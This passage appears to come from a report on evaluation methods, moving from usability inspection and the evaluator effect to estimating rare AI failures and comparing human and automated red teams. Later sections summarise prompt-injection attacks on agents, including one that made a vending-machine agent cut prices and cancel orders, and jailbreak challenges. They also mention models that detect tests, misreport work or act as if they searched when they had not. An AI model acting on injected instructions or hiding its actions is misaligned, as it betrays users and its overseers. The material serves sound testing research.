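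Nakamura and colleagues compared inspection with user testing on a website for a government traffic department. Ten inspectors found more problems than tests with ten users did, and they caught most of the major problems that the users had. This held even for the five inspectors with only classroom experience. However, one of the researchers had invented the inspection method, and the users worked for the company developing the site. The users rated the site very positively despite the trouble they had just had with it, so the company would have learned little from their ratings alone. Frøkjær and Hornbæk (2008) also found that think-aloud user tests added few problems to those that inspections had found.

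### Did the extra problems matter?

A longer list of problems is better only if the problems are real, and most of these experiments counted every plausible report. Gray and Salzman describe a more demanding test by Bailey and colleagues, who fixed the reported problems and measured whether users did better. A heuristic evaluation had identified 29 problems in a small telephone-enquiry program. Each group of five users tried a different version. The researchers fixed two problems after watching the first group, two more after the second, and one after the third. Another group used a version with all 29 problems fixed.

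Users completed their tasks faster after the first two repairs, but no later version improved on that, including the one with all 29 repairs. The researchers repeated the experiment with a graphical version of the program, in which a heuristic evaluation had flagged 43 problems, and got the same pattern. This is good evidence that many of the extra problems did not slow users down, but it does not show that they were all false alarms. Total task time can miss a message that confuses or annoys people without delaying them, and with five users per version, a small improvement could easily go unnoticed.

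A case study by John and Mashyna, which Gray and Salzman also discuss, gives even worse figures for a cognitive walkthrough. The walkthrough predicted 18 problems that a user test could have confirmed, and the user test revealed 37 that the walkthrough could have predicted. Only two problems were on both lists, which gives a thoroughness of 5% and a validity of 11%. John warned that other researchers make methods appear to agree by sorting problems into broad types. Two methods may both find "menu problems" but in different menus, and the developer needs to know which item in which menu to change.

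In one of Nielsen's studies, a user test confirmed 17 of 40 core problems from a heuristic evaluation. Nielsen argued that the other 23 were still usability problems, but that the particular users in the test could not have revealed them. This is plausible for some problems, since a beginner won't notice that a program lacks shortcuts for experienced users. As a general defence it goes too far, because it could excuse any failed prediction. To make it testable, an inspector would have to say in advance which users a problem will affect, so that testers could recruit them.

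### Seventeen teams and one hotel website

In 2003, Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries, who had led the Hewlett-Packard experiment, persuaded 17 leading usability teams to evaluate the booking site of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. This was CUE-4, the fourth in a series of comparative usability evaluations. Eight teams inspected the site and nine ran user tests. Each team chose its own version of the method and reported up to 50 problems. Lauesen and Musgrove analysed the results, and Musgrove merged around 600 reports into 145 distinct problems.

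Both kinds of team reported 72 of these problems, while 34 came only from inspection teams and 39 only from user-testing teams. With user testing as the standard, the inspections found 72 of the 111 true problems, a thoroughness of 65%, and 72 of the 106 problems they reported were true, a validity of 68%. Lauesen and Musgrove instead divide both kinds of error by the 111 problems that user testing found, which gives 35% missed and 31% false. By either calculation, the inspectors did better than Lauesen's rule of thumb for early inspections of a mock-up, which is that inspectors miss half of the true problems and half of what they report is false.

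Lauesen and Musgrove then asked whether inspection caused these errors. Suppose five of the 17 teams report a certain problem. If the method makes no difference, those five are a random draw from nine user-testing teams and eight inspection teams. The chance that exactly four of them ran user tests is 16.3%, so a four-to-one split is only weak evidence that user testing is better at finding that problem. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated the expected splits for all 145 problems. Their figures imply that chance alone would produce about 31 problems reported only by inspection teams and 37 reported only by user-testing teams, and the actual numbers were 34 and 39. Most of the apparent misses and false alarms are therefore what we would expect if 17 equally able teams had all used the same method.

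Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference between the methods, with one exception. Among the problems that only one team reported, and which that team considered serious, 20 came from inspectors and 11 from user tests. A split favouring inspection this strongly would occur by chance only 3.8% of the time. They suspect that the inspectors judged such problems more harshly, because it is hard for an expert to tell how much trouble a problem will cause ordinary users.

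Lauesen and Musgrove say that the data confirmed the equality of the two methods "with high accuracy". That is too strong, because a test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none, and user testing found five problems much more often than inspection did, when about two would be expected by chance. They are more careful about where the result applies. The site was already running, so inspectors could try it out as if they were customers. The teams were among the best in the world and tried to think of unusual bookings. Few obvious problems remained after a year of daily use. Two junior evaluators looking at a paper sketch would be working in very different conditions, so the result may not apply to them.

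### The evaluator effect

Fifty-four of the 145 problems in CUE-4 were each reported by only one team. This is the evaluator effect on a large scale, and it occurred among the user-testing teams as well as the inspectors. Researchers usually measure the effect for two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. If one evaluator reports ten problems and another reports eight, with three in common, the agreement is 3/15, or 20%. With more than two evaluators, they average the figure over every pair.

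*The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, found that average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% for heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthroughs and think-aloud tests. No method was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Sauro collected 33 results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median agreement of 27%. In CUE-4, average agreement was 10.5% among the inspection teams and 17% among the user-testing teams.

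User testing has an evaluator effect because observers have to decide what counts as a struggle and what caused it. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found in total, 20% were found by all four and 46% by only one. Agreement was higher on severe problems, with 41% found by all four and 22% by only one. Sauro's median rises to 59% for studies in which the evaluators watched the same users, so much of the disagreement in other studies, though not all, comes from differences in tasks, users and methods.

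Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers compare the lists. Musgrove chose to count black text on a dark green background as one problem rather than two when it appeared on two screens. Sauro notes that only one of the studies he reviewed defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem. A stricter matching rule would lower the agreement without changing what the evaluators saw.

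The evaluator effect weakens every comparison that treats user test results as the truth. If only one observer lists the real problems, an inspector's apparent false alarm may be a real problem that the observer missed. Hertzum and Jacobsen consider it highly questionable to treat the findings of a think-aloud study with a single evaluator as an authoritative list. Their simplest remedy is to use several evaluators in both user tests and inspections.

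### Gray and Salzman's critique

Gray and Salzman reviewed the experiments of Jeffries, Karat, Desurvire and their colleagues, along with two by Nielsen. Most of the experiments had very few evaluators, so one unusually good or bad person could decide the result. Gray and Salzman call this the "Wildcard effect". The experimenters often gave different methods to different kinds of people, and then credited the method with what may have been a difference in skill. They also tended to count problems without checking for false alarms, which rewards whoever names the most. Gray and Salzman then went through the claims of each paper. For Jeffries and colleagues, their main objections were these:

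| Claim | Objections |
|---|---|
| Heuristic evaluation gave the best results: the most problems, the most serious ones and the lowest cost | Four independent inspectors competed with a single team or tester for each other method; software engineers, not specialists, applied the guidelines and the walkthrough; only the inspectors worked at their own pace |
| Heuristic evaluation needs several people with expertise | The experiment did not vary the number of inspectors or their expertise |
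| Heuristic evaluation produces many minor, one-off problems | The raters knew or could guess the source of a report; nobody checked for false alarms |
| User testing is good at finding serious and recurring problems and avoids minor ones | The severity ratings may have favoured reports that mentioned users |
| User testing cost the most and still missed many serious problems | One specialist ran the test; nobody matched problems across methods |
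| Guidelines were best for general and recurring problems but missed many severe ones | Two of the three engineers already knew HP-VUE |
| The walkthrough did about as well as the guidelines | Each method had one team, and the two teams may have found quite different problems |

The number of independent lists matters most to the inspectors' threefold lead over user testing. Because of the evaluator effect, four people working separately will produce a longer combined list than one team, whatever method they use. No single inspector found more than 42 problems, compared with 31 in the user test and 35 for each team of engineers, so one inspector's lead over the user test was at most about a third. All four inspectors together still used only 35 hours, against the tester's 199.

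Gray and Salzman wrongly state that Jeffries and colleagues performed no statistical analyses. The paper reports tests on the severity ratings and on the kinds of problem found. But the severity test used the seven raters as its sample, and the others used counts of problems, so we can't tell from these tests whether four other specialists, or another tester, would have produced similar results.

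The inspectors at Hewlett-Packard relied on their own experience rather than a short list of heuristics, so Gray and Salzman call their method an expert review. Nielsen nevertheless cited the experiment as independent confirmation that heuristic evaluation is efficient. At most, it supports asking several specialists for their opinion, because it didn't test whether Nielsen's heuristics help them.

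### The replies

In her reply, *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, Mackay accepted the critique and praised its authors for taking on such influential work. She thought that applying laboratory methods directly in a workplace gives poor results, but that relying on anecdotes wastes the opportunity to learn something. She recommended the established methods for field experiments, which help researchers identify the likely sources of error in advance. Because every study has to trade off realism, precise control and results that apply to other people, she also advised researchers to study the same question in several ways and see where the answers agree, which she calls triangulation.

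Her example came from a company where she had tested computer tutoring for a text editor. Half of the advice was relevant to what the learner was doing, and the rest arrived at effectively random moments. People learned the commands equally well either way, so judging by test scores alone, the cheaper random tutor seemed good enough. Yet all but one of them disliked the random advice. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have been confident in a wrong, or at least incomplete, answer.

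Others defended the original experiments before the review appeared. One anonymous referee objected that Gray and Salzman had treated practical advice in the papers' closing sections as findings. Gray and Salzman replied that authors should label such advice as opinion, since busy readers will take it for a result. They answered the suggestion that bad information is better than none by saying they would rather trust their own expert judgement.

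A competent inspection of ordinary software seems to find around half of the problems that a user test reveals. Desurvire's specialists predicted 44% of the problems in a user test. Maguire and Isherwood's inspectors found about half, as did the evaluators in a study of four dental record systems that Maguire and Isherwood summarise. In CUE-4 the figure was 65%. These studies have different weaknesses, so on Mackay's approach their rough agreement is more convincing than any of them alone. Estimates of validity vary much more, from about a tenth to two-thirds, and depend heavily on whether the users ever reached the parts of the product that the inspectors criticised.

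### What carries over to AI systems

These experiments all used software that responds in the same way to the same click, so the figure of one half should not be applied to an AI system. The evaluator effect is more likely to apply. Hertzum and Jacobsen trace it to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem, and inspectors of AI systems face all three. Inspectors of the travel company's booking agent would each invent different requests and have a different idea of an acceptable answer. Two inspectors who typed the same request might also receive different replies.

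The video studies suggest a way to separate these causes. If the company gives all three inspectors the same saved conversations, any remaining disagreement must come from their judgement. If they agree on the saved conversations but find different problems when they run their own, they are probably trying different things or getting different replies. In that case, adding inspectors or runs would help more than improving the definition of failure.

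The near-equality between inspection and user testing in CUE-4 probably carries over less well to AI agents. Those inspectors could stand in for customers because a booking form works the same way whoever fills it in, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on how people phrase their requests. A specialist who writes "Please cancel only the Friday night of booking two" will not see what happens when a customer writes "cant do friday, sort it". Inspectors can imitate such messages only if they think of them, and the Hewlett-Packard user who deleted a home directory did something nobody had planned.

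False alarms also take a different form. An inspector of HP-VUE usually predicted that somebody would have trouble, whereas an inspector of the travel agent can often produce a conversation in which the agent cancelled the wrong nights. The company then knows that the failure happened, but not how often it will happen again or whether any real customer would write the message that caused it. Other reports are still predictions that the company can check only with customers, such as a complaint that they will not understand the agent's summary of a fare.

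Gray and Salzman's objections apply almost unchanged to comparisons of AI testing methods. If ten people attack a model separately and one automated system attacks it once, the people can find more failures because different evaluators notice different problems (the evaluator effect). A fair comparison would give both sides similar skill and access, hide the source of each report from the judges, and match failures across the two sides' lists before counting them.

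## How many evaluators, users or test runs are enough?

Because different people notice different problems, each person added to an inspection or a user test usually finds something new. Each also repeats much of what the others have reported, so the gains shrink as more people are added. Nielsen and Landauer's 1993 paper gave a formula for this, and many designers concluded from it that five users are enough.

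### The detection formula

Suppose the travel company's booking agent has *N* problems, and every evaluator has the same chance, λ, of noticing any one of them. This chance is the detection rate. One evaluator misses a given problem with probability 1 − λ. If the evaluators work independently, the chance that *i* of them all miss it is (1 − λ)ⁱ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ. Across all *N* problems, the expected number found is

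Found(*i*) = *N*(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ).

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to 13 sets of results from 11 user tests and heuristic evaluations, and it matched them closely. On average, *N* was 41 and λ was 0.31. With those values, the first evaluator finds about 13 problems, the fifth adds three and the tenth adds less than one. Five evaluators together find 84% of the problems, or about 35.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages, from 0.12 to 0.58 across studies. At 0.12, the rate for a large office package, five users find only 47% of the problems. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, and the rate was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system. By the formula, two of the best-qualified evaluators would find 82% of the problems, while five untrained ones would find 69%.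 For a company with a small budget, the evaluators' expertise may matter more than their number.

### Estimating what is left

A team doesn't know *N* or λ when it starts, but it can estimate both from the first two evaluators. The formula gives Found(1) = *N*λ and Found(2) = *N*λ(2 − λ). Dividing the second by the first leaves 2 − λ, so

λ = 2 − Found(2)/Found(1), and *N* = Found(1)/λ.

Suppose two evaluators of the travel agent each report 12 problems, four of them in common, which makes 20 different problems. Then λ is 2 − 20/12, or 0.33, and *N* is 36, so 16 problems remain unfound. If whoever merges the lists decides that one of the four shared problems is really two, the total found becomes 21, λ falls to 0.25 and *N* rises to 48, which leaves 27. If they instead find a fifth match, only about ten remain. The estimate depends almost entirely on the overlap between the lists, and people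 often disagree about whether two descriptions refer to the same problem.

Nielsen and Landauer measured how much such estimates vary. With four people, the standard deviation of the estimated *N* was 21% of the number of problems observed. It fell to 11% with five and 5% with ten. They considered estimates from two or three people highly variable and those from about six or more reasonably tight. But tight estimates can all be wrong in the same direction if the formula doesn't fit.

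### Why the average misleads

The formula uses one detection rate for every problem. Suppose instead that half of the travel agent's problems have a rate of 0.60 and half have a rate of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, but the results are very different.

| Evaluators | Found if every rate is 0.31 | Found if half are 0.60 and half 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 15 | over 99% | 63% |
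| 57 | almost 100% | 84% |

Five evaluators find nearly all of the easy problems and about a tenth of the hard ones. Additional evaluators mostly report the same easy problems again.

A formula based on the average rate of discovery overstates how many different problems a team finds whenever some problems are easier to find than others. Nielsen and Landauer knew that rates differ, but they thought a single rate could still describe the whole set. They modelled the discovery of each problem as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at a steady average rate, and Poisson processes add up to another Poisson process. That sum describes the total number of reports, including repeats, but the formula is meant to predict the number of different problems. Repeated reports of an easy problem raise the average rate without adding to the list of problems found.

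Unequal rates also make the team underestimate how many problems are left. If the agent has 40 problems, split as in the table, one evaluator finds about 12.4 and two together find about 17.6. The equations then give an *N* of 21 instead of 40. After five evaluators, the team has found about 22 problems, and a sixth evaluator would add only half a problem on average. The team would reasonably conclude that it had finished, although about 18 problems would remain undiscovered.

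### The dispute over five users

Jared Spool and Will Schroeder disputed the rule in their 2001 paper *Five Users Is Nowhere Near Enough*. The usability consultancy Syntagm (2001) reported that their tests with 18 users found fewer than half of a website's predicted problems. Syntagm explained that usability tests had traditionally set well-defined tasks, while Spool's team gave users more open ones. People given the same narrow task visit the same few screens and run into the same problems. When they can choose what to buy, they go to different parts of the site, so a smaller share of them run into each problem.

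*Eight is Not Enough*, an article from Spool's firm Center Centre, describes a test of an online music shop in which the first five users revealed 35% of the problems. Some serious problems appeared only with later users. The firm estimated that the site had over 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests. It noted that earlier researchers had mostly tested software products, which can be simpler than a shopping site.

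These percentages are uncertain because nobody had the full list of problems. If five users found 35% of them, the formula gives a detection rate of about 0.08, and 18 users should then have found almost 80%, but the reported figure is less than half. If both accounts describe the same site, either the later users found fewer problems than a single rate predicts, or the two percentages use different totals. The figure of 600 is an extrapolation with these weaknesses.

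Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, avoided much of this difficulty by testing 60 users and then drawing random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A company runs its test once and can't tell whether its group was good or bad, so the worst case matters as much as the average. The study covered only one product, whose problems were fairly easy to find. A problem that affects one user in a thousand would probably not have appeared among the 60.

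Cockton and Woolrych saw the same effect in a study of 12 users. Different sets of six would have given a team very different ideas of which problems existed, how often they occurred and how severe they were. Users came in the order they were available, so the findings from the "first six" depended on scheduling.

The best argument for small tests is that designers change the product between them. Nielsen and Landauer noted that a team would rarely test one version until it had found every problem, because repairs introduce new ones. It makes more sense to test an early version lightly, fix it and test again. Five users can therefore be a sensible number for one round of repairs, although Nielsen and Landauer estimated that, after counting costs, the optimum for a single round on a medium-large project was 15. A company about to release an AI agent usually wants to claim that few problems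 remain, and a test with five users can't support that claim.

### Why more analysts can make a list worse

Additional inspectors report false alarms as well as real problems. Cockton and Woolrych combined the predictions of up to 18 analysts and compared them with the results of user testing. As the number of analysts grew, thoroughness rose and then levelled off, while validity fell. Effectiveness, the product of the two, peaked at seven analysts, stayed the same at eight and then declined slightly.

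Suppose, for example, that the agent has 20 real failure modes, each analyst has a 0.31 chance of detecting each one, and every analyst also reports one false alarm that nobody else reports. Each additional analyst will find fewer new failure modes on average, but will still add one false alarm to the list.

| Analysts | Hits | False alarms | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
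| 3 | 13.4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 18.5 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 19.9 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The peak in this example also falls at seven analysts, but only because of the numbers chosen, so seven is not a recommended team size. With two false alarms per analyst, the peak moves to six. It also depends on keeping everything that anyone reports and on treating misses and false alarms as equally harmful. If the travel company can check a reported failure in a minute by running the request again, it can tolerate many false alarms and should keep adding analysts well beyond the peak.

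### Failures too rare to meet by chance

The same reasoning works for an AI system's rare failures, with test queries in place of evaluators. If a failure occurs on a fraction *p* of queries, the chance that *n* independent queries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* queries (3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20). If a failure occurs once in 10,000 queries, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

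Statisticians also use this calculation in reverse, called the rule of three. If *n* independent queries produce no failures, we can be 95% confident the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In an OpenAI study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give the example of 100,000 sampled conversations, where a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

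A clean result gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, which may be far above the true rate. If the travel company runs 30,000 queries without a failure and then handles a million a month, the result is consistent with anything from zero to 100 failures a month. If the judge who marks the replies overlooks half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They trained a small model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs, both the original and the retrained model typically made no timing mistakes, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had. Measuring a failure rate takes many more queries than finding a single failure.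 To estimate a one-in-10,000 rate to within about 20%, a tester needs to see around 100 failures, which takes a million queries.

### When test queries differ from real ones

The rule of three applies only to the kind of query that the company sampled. Suppose one customer in 1,000 asks the travel agent to change a booking made under a former surname, and the agent always gets this wrong. If the company's staff write 30,000 test questions and none mentions a former surname, they may find no failures. The company would then put the failure rate below one in 10,000, although the rate among customers is at least one in 1,000.

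If failures depend on the question, repeats of the same question don't count as independent queries. Even if 300 questions are asked a hundred times each without a failure, up to about 1% of questions like these could still cause failures.

One way to get realistic queries is to reuse real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the actual rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

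The simulation did less well overall for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study. On average, it was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful for the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer to the actual rate than that assumption did for eight of them.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, and changes in what users asked contributed much less. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.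 Tests of an agent that uses tools therefore need realistic tool responses as well as realistic queries.

The model may also behave differently if it can detect a test. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Transcripts from the simulation looked much more like real use.

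A company without such records can use someone else's conversations, with some loss of accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions for recent OpenAI models were within about a factor of three on average. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting what work the model had done. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so the travel company could learn little from it about cancelled hotel nights.

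### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Williams and colleagues note that even a realistic simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million. Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures from a small test. They measured each query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour) and extrapolated from the ten highest values to a larger number of queries.

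The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction scoring above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion.

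Suppose that in a test of the travel agent, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 10⁴ chance of producing a wrong cancellation, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for the riskiest of 10,000.

| Riskiest query in | Chance of a failure on that query | How obtained |
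|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 18 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written queries about each. When they used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

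Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, because a computer can calculate it in a single step. In a smaller experiment that also counted other harmful answers, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far short of the billions that a popular model receives. The test queries and the queries being forecast also came from the same source.

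*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a small test misses a rare kind of query. In one experiment, unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the queries, so a test of 44 queries would usually contain none, while a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary queries then doesn't help predict the attacks' effects. Schwarzer and Niekum also used real WildChat messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models.

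Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can succeed. They therefore retrained the models to fail more predictably, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a simple navigation task. They caution that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse guide to safety.

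### Making rare failures common

A tester who already knows which failure to look for can also study an altered version of the model that fails more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how many failures a test can miss when it samples only one reply per request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once by always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

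Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the adjustment. Suppose the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to give each harmful answer. The tester then counts each one as a thousandth of a failure. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, they count as 0.05 failures, a rate of one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

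Failure rates are also sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about making a person feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise failure rate for one wording of a customer's request may therefore poorly predict the rate for another. The researchers successfully forecast the worst case among wordings they had held back, but they split the rephrasings at random, so most of the held-back wordings were probably similar to ones they had tested.

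Reichherzer and colleagues' method goes further for failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model before and after training, reverse the change in its word probabilities, and continue in that direction until the failure is common enough to measure. They then extrapolate back to the failure rate of the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates down to around one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

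At still lower rates, testers have to choose which kind of error they prefer. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often tiny models produce outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Methods that searched for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, so it scored worse on a neutral scoring rule but better on one that heavily penalised underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

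All these techniques require access to the model's internal workings or its full word probabilities. A travel company that rents a model from a developer usually has neither.

### Aiming at a rare case

An expert can find some rare failures just by thinking of unusual cases, such as an infant travelling without a seat. But finding a fault this way doesn't show how often customers will meet it. If an expert tries 20 awkward bookings and the agent mishandles three, the 15% failure rate applies only to the bookings the expert chose. Jones and colleagues describe the same problem in programs that search for failures, which can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

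The company can estimate the failure rate by combining the expert's idea with two measurements. Suppose its past records show that one request in 5,000 involves an infant without a seat. It writes 100 such requests in different words, and the agent fails on 40. The overall failure rate for this case is then about 40% of one in 5,000, or one in 12,500. Random testing would need about 37,500 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The estimate is reliable only if the 100 requests resemble what customers write. The company also has to repeat the calculation for every case on the expert's list, and it gets no rate for cases the expert didn't think of.

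## Do human red teams or automated ones find more?

An expert may guess that a booking agent mishandles infants without a seat, but finding out how often takes many requests. Similarly, people can attack a system by hand, using what they know about it, while a model can attack it thousands of times overnight. In most recent comparisons, automated red teams succeeded more often than human ones, sometimes by a wide margin. But nearly all of these comparisons gave the attackers a fixed set of goals and counted how many they reached. They therefore measure which side is better at causing failures that somebody has already named, and are much weaker evidence of which side discovers more failure modes.

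Several of them concern prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. For the travel company's agent, this might be a hotel's room description.

### GPT-Red and the crowd

The widest gap between human and automated red teams comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced a model the company had trained to attack other models. GPT-Red found a working prompt injection against GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

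*GPT-Red*, the accompanying paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes how the attacker was trained. The attacker practised against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks that worked. Automatic checks rejected attacks that altered parts of the scenario a real outsider could not reach. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, in which a model that has already learned from text practises particular skills.

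The scenarios came from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. For each scenario, the organisers set in advance the user's task, where the attacker could insert text and the harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios on its own systems for GPT-Red, which had not trained on them.

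The 13% for humans is hard to interpret because the announcement does not explain how it was calculated. In the original competition, participants found at least one successful attack on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). No model had a lower share, including GPT-5.1, which joined partway through. If OpenAI had pooled everyone's attacks in the same way, the human figure should have been at least 35%, unless its rebuilt scenarios or its scoring differed. The 13% may describe a typical human attack rather than the crowd's combined results. That would fit Wallace and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5, a model without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack for each scenario.

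GPT-5.5 did better when it could try an attack on the target and revise it based on the result. GPT-Red, which had trained to work this way, did better still, so some of its lead over people comes from repeated access to the target and some from training. People in the competition could also revise their attacks before submitting them, but we can't tell from the gap between 84% and 13% how they would have done with as many tries as GPT-Red.

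OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The travel company would worry about the same kinds of failure. It cannot use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, so it has to choose between people and whatever automated tools it can obtain.

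OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, those that arrive in the user's own messages. This figure can't be compared directly with the 84%, because it is a share of attempts rather than scenarios. The model was also trained on this attacker's methods, so a person with a different approach might do better. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming.

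### When attackers choose their own method

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) used far more data but had less control over who did what. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site that the researchers' company, Dreadnode, runs. In each of 30 challenges, the user had to get past a language model's protections to obtain a code that proved success. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

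These percentages count each user's work on a challenge as one case, however many attempts it took. Mulla and colleagues classed a case as automated if the user automated any of the work, and in 187 of the 347 automated cases the user also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded less often than the purely automated ones (63.1% versus 76.9%), though users may have mixed methods because a challenge was giving them trouble.

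Users chose their own method. People who write a script to attack a model may be more skilled or determined than those who type a few prompts, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve in minutes, so the automated cases probably included more of the hard ones.

How the researchers classified sessions also matters. They first labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after three prompts would count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight, while only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, a session of eight would succeed about 15% of the time and a session of 472 almost always. Real challenges varied far too much for this calculation to predict actual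 success rates, but it shows that making more attempts could by itself produce a large gap.

When people succeeded, they were often faster than automated attacks. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, which is nearly eight times as long, although the paper also gives the ratio as 5.2. In one example, a person solved a challenge on the twelfth attempt, while an automated session on a different challenge needed 614. Mulla and colleagues caution that the speed difference is partly because the challenges people solve by hand are easier.

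### When both sides get the same number of queries

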